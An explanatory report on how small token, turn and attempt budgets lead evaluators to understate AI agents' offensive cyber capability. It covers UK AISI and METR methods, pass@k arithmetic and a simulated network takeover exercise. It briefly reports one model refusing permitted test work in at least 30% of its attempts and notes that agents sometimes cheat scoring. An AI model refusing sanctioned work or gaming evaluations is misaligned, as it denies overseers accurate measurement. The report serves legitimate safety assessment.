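# How small test budgets understate what AI agents can do

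## How an agent is tested, and what limits the test

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. Developers, governments and independent organisations test what agents can do, including harmful tasks such as breaking into computer networks. Nearly every test sets a budget, which limits the tokens, turns, hours or dollars an agent may use in one attempt. If an agent fails a task that it would have completed with a larger budget, its score is only a lower bound on its capability. This matters most in safety assessments, because a low score may be used to justify releasing a model, and someone with more money than the tester may later use that model for the same task. Researchers call the computation used to run a model inference compute, or test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used to train it.

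### One attempt at one task

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has described one of its test set-ups in detail. The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must find a secret string of text, the flag, by exploiting a weakness in software. UK AISI wrote a sample task to show what the real ones look like. It involves a remote machine named "victim". The agent cannot log in to this machine, but it can communicate with a program listening on one of the machine's network ports and read that program's source code in a local file.

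The model only reads and writes text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, gives it tools, manages its memory and controls when it continues or stops. In UK AISI's set-up, the scaffold opens with a 144-word message that instructs the model to work without help from a user and describes its tools: a command line, Python, two programs for taking compiled software apart, and a tool for submitting the flag. The task comes next. The model replies with some reasoning, perhaps a comment, and a tool call, such as a command to print the source code. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. The model then rereads the whole conversation, except its earlier reasoning, and chooses its next action. Each cycle is called a turn. If the model writes a message without calling a tool, the scaffold inserts a line asking it to carry on. On the sample task, an agent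 might read the code, notice that the program never checks the length of a message, write a script to exploit this, see the script crash, and spend the next thirty turns finding out why.

Each turn uses tokens, the units of text (a short word, or part of a longer one) that a model reads and writes. Because the model re-reads the conversation on every turn, its total token use grows much faster than the conversation does. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens. After *n* turns the model has processed 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. That is 55,000 after 10 turns and just under 2.5 million after 70, when the conversation itself is only 70,000 tokens long. UK AISI stopped attempts at 2.5 million tokens, so this agent would get about 70 turns.

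The number also depends on which tokens the tester counts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how agents use long budgets, counts both input and output, including stored input that the model rereads. If the imaginary model wrote half of the new text on each turn, a tester who counted only output would record 35,000 tokens for the same 70 turns.

The context window, the most text that a model can take in at once, also limits long runs. *Beyond Compaction* explains that, without some intervention, the session either stops when the window fills or starts to drop its oldest content, including anything that later decisions need. In UK AISI's set-up, the attempt ended when the window filled. Other scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary so that the agent can continue. UK AISI's *Compaction*, part of the manual for Inspect, the institute's open-source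 testing software, describes the usual procedure. When the conversation reaches 90% of the context window, a model summarises the task, the state of the work, the important discoveries and the next steps. The scaffold keeps the original instructions and replaces everything else with the summary. An agent can also save notes to files beforehand. Summaries lose detail, and an agent may well repeat a mistake that its summary left out. But in a scaffold without compaction, the context window is a second cap that the official budget does not show.

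An attempt is one independent run from a fresh start, and it ends with a successful submission or at a limit. Each model made ten attempts at each task. A submission is one answer, here a flag, and UK AISI let its agents make as many submissions as they liked, with a tool that checked each one. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, another part of the Inspect manual, the software stops a run at the limit and scores whatever is there, "nearly always" as incorrect, so an agent two commands away from the flag gets the same zero as one that never understood the program.

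### The kinds of limit, and why evaluators set them

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) collects the limits that developers and benchmark authors have published. The examples below come from that survey and concern three public benchmarks: FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work).

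| Limit | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes, or only what it writes | 1 million per attempt on FrontierMath |
| Turns | Calls to the model | 50 to 250 on SWE-Bench Pro |
| Wall-clock time | Time on the clock, including waiting | 10 minutes to 3.3 hours on Terminal-Bench, depending on the task |
| Dollars | Token use at the provider's prices | $2 in the original SWE-Bench Pro paper |
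| Submissions | Answers within one attempt | One on Terminal-Bench |
| Attempts | Fresh starts at the same task | Five on Terminal-Bench |

These units do not convert into one another at fixed rates. From their own runs, McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 50 turns on SWE-Bench Pro correspond to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million. By that estimate, five times the turns use over thirty times the tokens, which is roughly what one would expect when later turns re-read more text. Dollar cost is not proportional to tokens either, because providers charge less for input that they have stored. In the sample price list in the Inspect manual, a stored token costs between a tenth and a twentieth as much as a fresh one. Wall-clock time depends on how busy the provider's servers are, so Inspect also offers a limit on working time, which leaves out most of the waiting.

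Readers often cannot tell which limits applied to a test. Of the 61 sources in the survey (papers, developers' reports and leaderboards), 42 did not report a token budget, 47 did not report a time limit, and 28 did not report how many submissions the agent could make.

Evaluators still have good reasons to set limits. Without them, some runs would never end, because an agent can get stuck on a task it has no realistic chance of finishing, or a command can hang indefinitely. Raising the token cap also raises the potential cost of every attempt. UK AISI's exercise tested nine models on 71 tasks, with ten attempts at each, for a total of 6,390 attempts. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the test could use up to about 16 billion tokens; with a cap of 50 million, it could use about 320 billion. Limits also make scores comparable. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard does not let entrants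 change the time allowed for each task. If it did, a developer could climb the ranking by letting its model run longer.

### Failures that a larger budget would not cure

A low score can also come from poor elicitation. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI agents, describes its routine in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first try a new model on a small set of development tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model on a separate set of test tasks, six times on each. Afterwards they look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring and check whether the model had enough tokens.

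UK AISI's records show why such checks are necessary. One model, anonymised as B4, refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It typically refused through the submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Many of these runs lasted around 800 messages, and almost every message from the model was some form of apology. A larger token budget would only have produced more of the same. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it had not really attempted. Three other models worked for a while and then declared the task impossible or gave instructions to a user who was not there. An attempt that used up its budget therefore does not prove that a larger budget would have helped, and somebody has to check what the agent was doing when it stopped.

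### Time horizon

Many assessments express an agent's ability as a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. To estimate it, METR first establishes how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying professionals to do it. It then fits a logistic curve that relates the human time to the model's chance of success. In its simplest form the curve is

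*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with *h* = 2 hours and *k* = 1. The formula gives it a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 80% on a 30-minute task and 20% on an eight-hour task, so its 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

Time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

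Time horizon estimates are imprecise. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose to 214 minutes, with a confidence interval of 117 to 480 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons with a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

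The tests are weakest on long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. In November 2026, METR published its next update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Budgets matter most for long tasks, because a task that takes a person longer generally takes an agent more tokens.

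### What a score measures, and for whom

A model might solve 40 of 100 tasks with 1 million tokens per task, 60 with 20 million, and 61 with 200 million. A tester who caps the budget at 1 million would report 40%, which is the score at that budget only. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls the plot of success against budget a capability curve. The curve's plateau is the part where more budget adds almost nothing, which for this model is at about 60%. If the tester stops while the curve is still rising, the reported score is a lower bound.

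A particular actor may get more or less out of the model than the plateau suggests. A student with $50 may get less than the tester did. An intelligence service may get more than 60%, because it can write a better scaffold for its purpose or have an engineer step in when the agent gets stuck. The plateau depends on both the model and the way it is run. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve can go flat because of a turn cap, a timeout or poor handling of the context window, even when the model could still use more computation.

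A well-resourced actor here means a state agency, large company, wealthy criminal group or anyone else that can spend far more on a single goal than a tester spends on a single task. The tester's limits on tokens, turns, dollars and attempts do not apply to such an actor, which can start a thousand attempts and keep the one that works. The context window is still the same for everyone, and an operation may have a deadline. The actor may even have fewer submissions than the test allows, because a wrong guess on a live system can lock an account or alert the defenders. Whether the actor learns that an answer is right depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback realistic where an outside check exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning.

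UK AISI points out that as the cost per token falls, more people may be able to afford capabilities that were once prohibitively expensive. Safety assessors therefore need to determine whether a model failed because it cannot do the task or because the test's budget ran out before they treat the failure as reassuring.

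## The arithmetic of caps and single attempts

### Reading a curve off a set of runs

To draw a capability curve, a tester needs one number from each attempt: how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. Call this number *κᵢ* for attempt *i*. McFadyen and colleagues count the attempt as 0 up to that point and as 1 afterwards. An attempt that never succeeds counts as 0 throughout. The curve at a budget of *t* tokens is the mean over all *N* attempts:

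*S*(*t*) = (number of attempts with *κᵢ* ≤ *t*) / *N*

Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of ten tasks. With no cap on tokens, it would solve nine of them, after 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3, 6, 12, 30 and 80 million tokens, and would never solve the tenth. Its score depends on where the tester sets the cap.

| Cap per attempt | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 4 | 40% |
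| 10 million | 6 | 60% |
| 50 million | 8 | 80% |
| 100 million | 9 | 90% |

With the cap at 2.5 million, the tester records six zeros. The cap caused five of them and the agent's own limits caused one, but the scores alone do not show which is which. Statisticians call such data censored. Survival data from a medical trial are censored in the same way if the trial ends while some patients are still alive, because the researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long.

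A tester who has run the agent to 100 million tokens can read off its score at every smaller budget from the same run, but guessing its score at larger budgets is risky. With a cap of 25 million tokens, the agent would have scored 70%. It solves no tasks between 12 and 30 million tokens, so doubling the budget from 12.5 to 25 million would have added nothing, and the tester might well have concluded that the score had leveled off. With only ten tasks, a gap like this between solved tasks can easily arise by chance.

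The most demanding task in the example needs 400 times as many tokens as the least demanding. That is between eight and nine doublings, so each doubling of the budget adds roughly one task. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a similar pattern in real tests, where success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used. On such a curve, each further gain of ten points takes as many tokens as all the earlier gains combined.

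The definition also means that a curve can never fall, because an agent that finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one still counts as a success. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission of each run, in a test where the agents got no feedback, success rates dropped on most of their benchmarks. A user who takes the agent's last submission may therefore see a lower success rate than the curve shows.

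### One attempt and many

A limit on attempts hides successes in much the same way. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success, known as pass@k, is therefore

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An agent with a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt fails all of its first ten attempts 60% of the time, but succeeds at least once in a hundred attempts 99% of the time. The other rows of the table below use real success rates. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. It includes three sample problems on which a single answer was correct with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

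| One attempt | Ten attempts | A hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 17% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

Extra attempts help little on the easiest problem and a great deal on the hard ones. Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one answer each and 70.2% with a hundred. Yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that a lot of related work reports only pass@1, too often from a single run.

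In practice a tester does not know *p* and has to estimate pass@k from *n* attempts, of which *c* succeeded. Putting the observed rate *c*/*n* into the formula seems natural, but Chen and colleagues show that it gives a biased estimate. They use this one instead:

pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Say two of ten attempts succeed and the tester wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The simple formula with *p* = 20% gives 67%. The simple formula is too low on average because (1 − *p*)^*k* is a curve that bends upwards. An observed rate below the true one raises the predicted chance that all *k* attempts fail by more than an observed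 rate equally far above the true one lowers it.

The estimator works only for *k* up to *n*, so ten attempts cannot be used to estimate pass@100. If all ten fail, it returns zero for every *k* up to ten. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that pass@k describes repeated attempts by the model as it stands. Pass@k does not set an upper bound on what the model could do after further training, which matters if an actor can train it further.

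The best settings for an agent can also depend on how many attempts it gets. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because more varied answers are more likely to include a correct one. A tester who tunes the agent for single attempts will therefore tend to underestimate what it can do in a hundred.

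### What ten failures rule out

An agent that fails ten times out of ten may still have a fair chance of success. To find the highest plausible *p*, a tester can ask how large it could be before ten failures in a row became a surprise. Taking 5% as the threshold for surprise means solving (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Ten failures in ten attempts rule out a success rate above about 26% with 95% confidence. They do not rule out a rate of 20%, at which another ten attempts would produce at least one success 89% of the time. If all *n* attempts fail and *n* is large, the upper bound is close to 3/*n*, so it is about 3% after a hundred failures and about 1% after three hundred.

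To show that an actor will probably fail, a tester has to run many more attempts than the actor can. Suppose the actor can make 100 attempts, and the tester wants to show with 95% confidence that the actor's chance of at least one success is below 5%. The success rate per attempt would have to be below 0.051%, and establishing that takes about 5,840 attempts without a success. With the same thresholds, the tester needs roughly 58 failed attempts for every attempt the actor can make, whatever the actor's total. Few testers can afford this on a task where each attempt uses tens of millions of tokens.

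Zero successes on several tasks can be weak evidence that an agent is unable to do them. If an agent has a 5% chance of success per attempt on each of twenty tasks and makes ten attempts at each, it will fail every attempt on about twelve of the tasks. A reader might conclude that those twelve are beyond the agent and the other eight are not, even though all twenty are equally hard for it.

### Attempts that fail for the same reason

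All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. Starting each attempt fresh keeps information from passing between them, but they can still fail for the same reason, such as a budget that is too small. Since an attempt that runs out of budget counts as a failure, *p* is the chance of success within the cap. If a task takes 30 million tokens and the cap is 2.5 million, *p* is zero. A hundred attempts would all fail, even though together they would use 250 million tokens, over eight times what one successful run needs.

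A badly written prompt or a missing tool can have the same effect. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time with one wording of the instructions and never with another, and the tester picks a wording at random and keeps it for every attempt. The average success rate is 5%, for which the formula gives a 99% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. The true chance is about 50%, because half the time the tester has picked the wording that never works. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share hidden conditions, the chance of at least one success is never higher than the formula gives for the same average rate, and is usually lower. It also suggests checking how often *k* attempts all succeed. If attempts are independent and the average success rate is *p*, this should happen with probability *p*^*k*, and a much higher observed rate suggests that the attempts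 have something in common.

Averaging over tasks of different difficulty leads to the same error, and two recent benchmarks show how large it can be. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, a Claude Opus model attempted each of 25 tasks eight times. It passed six tasks every time, eleven some of the time and eight never, so it solved 68% at least once. Two attempts at the same task both passed about 33% of the time, so the average pass rate for one attempt must be at least 33%. If the rate were 33% on every task, the formula would predict that eight attempts solve about 96% of the tasks, far more than the actual 68%. A Gemini model passed no task all eight times but solved 76% at least once, so it might be more useful than Opus to someone who needs the right result only once. Opus would suit a bank that needs it every time.

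*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of 20 requests, again with eight attempts per chain. Depending on the model, an average attempt completed between 39% and 67% of the chains. If every chain were equally hard, even the model with the lowest rate would complete 98% of them at least once in eight attempts. The models actually completed between 60% and 84%, and no model completed 19 of the chains on any attempt. When two different models failed on the same chain, they first went wrong at the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% if the failures had been independent. Much of the difficulty evidently lay in particular requests, which rerunning the agent does not make easier.

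Hidden conditions also weaken the bound in the previous section, where ignoring them makes the agent look less capable than it is. If one bug in the scaffold caused all ten failures, the tester learned nothing new from the last nine. The 26% limit then applies only to the agent with that bug, and another user with a working scaffold might succeed on the first try.

### Ten thousand samples per problem

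*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the best-known measurement of repeated attempts, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from models that were modest even at the time. It measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Coverage kept rising as the number of answers grew from one to 10,000. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on a set of competitive programming problems, and the even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems.

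Most of these samples were single replies, but one of the five datasets involved agents. In SWE-bench Lite, an agent has to fix a reported fault in a real software project, and each attempt is a complete run with many turns. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of these tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best published single-attempt result for any system at the time was 43%, so a weaker model beat it through repetition alone. However, none of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues thought this was probably because the models' training had included less code.

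Coverage often rose in a fairly regular way. Brown and colleagues fitted it with

coverage ≈ exp(*a* × *k*^*b*)

where *k* is the number of samples, and *a* and *b* are negative numbers that differ by model and dataset. This is a much slower rise than the formula for a single problem would suggest. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out why. They checked the problems one at a time and found that on each of them the chance of total failure did shrink exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average was slow because a few problems had extremely low success rates and remained unsolved long after the model had solved the others.

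If the success rates of a set of problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 50%. On a problem with a 50% success rate, nine attempts all fail 0.2% of the time. But averaged over the whole set, the chance that *k* attempts all fail, (1 − *p*)^*k*, is 1/(*k* + 1), so nine attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%. Each tenfold cut in failures takes about ten times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the speed of the late rise depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero. To forecast the rise, they fit a distribution to the success rates of individual problems and calculate the rest of the curve from it. On synthetic data with a known answer, this method was as accurate as fitting the curve directly and used between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the computation. It still depends on a guess about the shape of the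 distribution near zero, where a tester sees only failures.

### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, but an actor still has to identify the correct one. Unit tests or a proof checker can do this automatically, and Brown and colleagues had such checks for three of their five datasets. For the other two, both sets of mathematics word problems, they tried taking the most common answer, taking the one that a separate scoring model rated highest, and combining the two methods. On the harder set, coverage for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, while the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Selection stopped improving at around 100 samples in these tests, or after "several hundred" according to the paper's abstract. Taking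 the most common answer fails when the model gives the correct one only once in a thousand tries, because a wrong answer will be more common.

Chen and colleagues found a similar gap on programming problems. With a hundred samples per problem, a version of Codex with extra training produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems. It solved 44.5% when only one of the hundred was submitted, chosen by the probability the model assigned to the text, and 37.7% when it generated only one sample. A pass@k score therefore describes what someone can achieve if they can tell when an attempt has succeeded, as a person trying to open a locked file can.

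An imperfect check can make an agent look more capable than it is. If the check wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of bad answers, the chance that it accepts at least one of *k* bad answers is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With an error rate of 1%, a hundred bad answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. McFadyen and colleagues used a language model to grade one of their benchmarks, and it wrongly accepted about 0.05% of incorrect answers, or one in 2,186. At that rate, false successes would add at most 0.5 percentage points to pass@10 and 4.9 to pass@100. The effect was probably smaller, since most of the grader's errors of either kind came from a few questions. Before reporting results for a thousand attempts, a tester needs to know how often the check is wrong.

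### Cost per success

An actor with money cares less about the number of attempts than about the cost of a success. If an attempt costs *C* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*, the actor needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost of one success is *C*/*p*. A tester can estimate this cost by dividing the total cost of all test attempts by the number that succeeded. UK AISI credits the measure to Irregular, a company that worked with the institute on its cyber tests.

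Take an agent that a tester has run with three different budgets:

| Cost of one attempt | Success rate | Attempts per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2% | 50 | $50 |
| $5 | 20% | 5 | $25 |
| $25 | 30% | 3.3 | $83 |

As the budget grows, the cost per success first falls and then rises. A $1 budget is usually wasted because the agent stops before it gets anywhere. With $25, most of the extra spending goes on runs that have already gone wrong, perhaps because the agent made an early mistake it cannot undo. UK AISI expected this pattern, found it on difficult tasks, and suggests using the point where cost per success is lowest to choose an efficient budget.

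But a tester who chose the $5 budget in the table for its low cost per success would report a 20% success rate and miss the rise to 30%. How much that matters depends on why the agent succeeds 20% of the time. If all the tasks are alike and every $5 attempt has a 20% chance, an actor with $25 can make five attempts and succeed 67% of the time, compared with 30% for a single $25 attempt. If instead the agent always solves the same 20 tasks out of 100 for $5, repeating the $5 attempts will never solve a new one. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 on all 100 tasks costs $2,000 more and adds ten successes, at $200 each. An actor whose goal is among those ten has to pay for the longer runs, and the $5 budget's average of $25 per success does not include that cost.

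When no attempt succeeds, the tester can give only a minimum for the cost of a success. Ten failures at $5 each are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 26%, so they show only that a success costs more than $19 on average, which is less than the $50 the tester has already spent.

Brown and colleagues found that repeated attempts by a cheap model can solve more tasks for less money than one attempt by a more expensive model. On SWE-bench Lite, using the same scaffold for all models, five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the tasks for a total of $10.80. One attempt solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The cost per solved task was about 12 cents for DeepSeek, 54 for GPT-4o and 64 for Claude. These figures include only the price of running the models. A 2026 METR review of ways to measure agents argues that testers should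 ideally include all costs, such as those of the experiments an agent runs. One could also count what an attacker would lose if caught on a failed try.

### A long run cut short on paper

Testers usually use long runs to plot the low end of a capability curve. If an agent with a budget of 50 million tokens solves a task after 3 million, the run counts as a failure at 1 million and a success at 5 million. McFadyen and colleagues also use this method to compare one long attempt with several short ones. For a total budget of *B* tokens, they take *k* long runs and check whether any of them produced a correct answer within its first *B*/*k* tokens. This saves a great deal of money because one set of runs covers every budget.

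Estimating success at smaller budgets by cutting long runs short assumes that the agent would have done the same things with less budget. METR points out that this holds only if an agent's actions depend on what has already happened in the run, and not on how much budget it expects to have left. An agent that knows it has 50 million tokens might spend the first 2 million reading all the code in a project. If it were told it had only 1 million, it might try the most obvious weakness first and succeed after 800,000. The long run, cut at 1 million, would count as a failure. If many runs are like this, the curve is too low at small budgets and exaggerates how much the agent gains from larger ones. The error can also go the other way, because an agent that knows its budget is small may rush and submit a careless answer that it would have corrected with a larger one.

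METR recommends telling agents their budget and how they will be scored, but says it is unclear how large the effect is in practice. A tester can measure it for a particular agent by rerunning a few tasks with a small budget that the agent knows about, then comparing the results with those of the long runs cut off at the same point.

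## Budget sweeps on cyber tasks and their effect on time horizons

A budget sweep measures one agent at many budgets to produce a capability curve. Cyber tasks suit this method well because a flag is either right or wrong, and an agent can test an exploit by running it. The agent can therefore notice mistakes and use a longer run to correct them.

### Caps of 50 million tokens and 1,000 turns

In March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular published a budget sweep in which each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of its private cyber tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million total tokens per attempt, twenty times its older cap of 2.5 million, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. UK AISI used compaction, and Irregular did something similar. They concluded that recent models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field.

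Agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That is about six tasks if UK AISI's set was about as large as the 71-task suite that McFadyen and colleagues later analysed. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. In UK AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each of the 4.6 doublings. If that trend continued, reaching 50% would take another 3.7 doublings, to about 650 million tokens per attempt.

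Individual runs were cheap. With the 50 million cap, UK AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for every run. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easier tasks to $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. A full evaluation is expensive because it needs many runs. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 100 tasks cost $5,000 per model. An attacker with one target pays only for the runs against it, so even a modestly funded attacker could afford budgets well above the usual test caps.

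Older models also gained from the larger budgets, but less. According to UK AISI, extra budget had rarely changed results until recently because many models soon stopped making progress. They lost track of the state of their work, recovered poorly from failures and planned badly over long stretches, so longer runs mostly just cost more. This explanation is plausible, but the sweep did not test it, since it measured only how far each model got and not which weakness stopped it.

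UK AISI lists several limits of its study. It had enough runs to show that success rises with budget but too few to estimate the success rates precisely, so the curves and their plateaus could shift with more data. A task that an agent solved once, after 40 million tokens, might have taken only 8 million on another try. UK AISI also could not separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. It ran old and new models with the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the models differ in how well they use a long run. But a newer model might, for example, benefit more from compaction because it writes better summaries. All the tasks were cyber tasks, and UK AISI notes that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

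McFadyen and colleagues extended the evidence to ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with five attempts at each of 71 tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, but the threshold for improvement was low. Between 25 and 50 million tokens, a model's success rate had to rise at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, or 0.3 points over that doubling. One extra success in a model's 355 attempts adds 0.28 points, so two were enough. The result rules out completely flat curves, but some of the ten may have been close to flat.

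*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an independent sweep, found a similar pattern on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks. It compared the full score of each completed run with the score after the first $0.80 of spending. Success rose with both dollars and tokens, but much more for some models than others. The extra money typically paid for longer exploration, more commands and more chances to recover. But on a benchmark of defensive work, Claude Opus 4.8 earned most of its points for less than $0.80, and further spending brought no meaningful improvement.

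### Why each doubling adds about as much as the last

In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain the steady gains by looking at one task at a time. For their full evaluation, they ran each of 107 tasks five times, with up to 50 million tokens per run. On a given task, the number of tokens an agent needed to succeed varied fairly little on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of success stays low at small budgets, climbs over a narrow range and then levels off. They approximate this S-shaped curve with a random-walk model, in which the agent's progress moves forwards and backwards partly by chance.

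The average over many tasks rises smoothly because each task's climb comes at a different budget. The average follows a straight line only if each doubling of the budget brings roughly the same number of new tasks within reach, so the line depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent.

One long run also behaves differently from a series of short attempts. If an agent kept starting afresh, it would have roughly the same small chance of success with every token, and the 90th percentile of tokens needed to succeed would be about 22 times the 10th. Jorgensen and colleagues found a much narrower spread, which suggests that an agent builds on its earlier work during a long run. The average gain per doubling of the budget is therefore a poor guide for an actor with one particular goal. Doubling the budget may make no difference to that goal, or it may turn near-certain failure into likely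 success.

Jorgensen and colleagues found that new models solve new tasks that are hard to predict from the results of older models, which makes extrapolation difficult. However, they could tell successive generations of models apart with only 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. A test with a small token budget may therefore show that a new model is better without showing what it can do with 50 million tokens.

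### A simulated company network

Capture-the-flag tasks test separate skills. UK AISI also built a longer exercise called The Last Ones, in which an agent has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. The agent starts with access to the network. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the exercise. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

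None of the models UK AISI tested finished the exercise with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to its July 2026 post. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have recorded no completions. At small budgets, the average number of completed steps is more informative than a pass-or-fail result because it shows partial progress.

In April, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected further gains beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues analysed five models on this exercise and found that three were still improving at the cap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and seemed unable to get further. A newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but only after completing most of the steps, and it finished the exercise in six of its ten attempts. It probably levelled off partly because an attempt that has completed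 all 32 steps cannot score any higher.

The upper ends of some curves are based on few runs. For three of the older models, UK AISI made 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. The figures also cover only one network. On a second exercise, Cooling Tower, the April version of Mythos Preview failed every time with up to 100 million tokens, and the newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts. Here the change came from the model, which suggests that some of the earlier failures were not due to the cap, or at least that a somewhat larger budget would not have prevented them.

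Neither exercise has active defenders or penalizes an agent for actions that would set off an alarm, so the agent can use extra tokens for trial and error without risk. On a monitored network, a longer attack would give defenders more chances to notice it, so a larger budget could help less.

### Why UK AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens

UK AISI also uses its capture-the-flag tasks to estimate time horizons. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives 80% horizons at a cap of 2.5 million tokens, including 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI had estimated in November 2025 that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did considerably better than either trend predicted.

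By then UK AISI knew that the cap understated what the models could do. It kept the cap to compare new models with old ones under the same conditions, and because without it the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Failures are needed to fix the position of the logistic curve. If a model solves tasks of every length in the test, a horizon of 20 hours fits the data about as well as one of 200.

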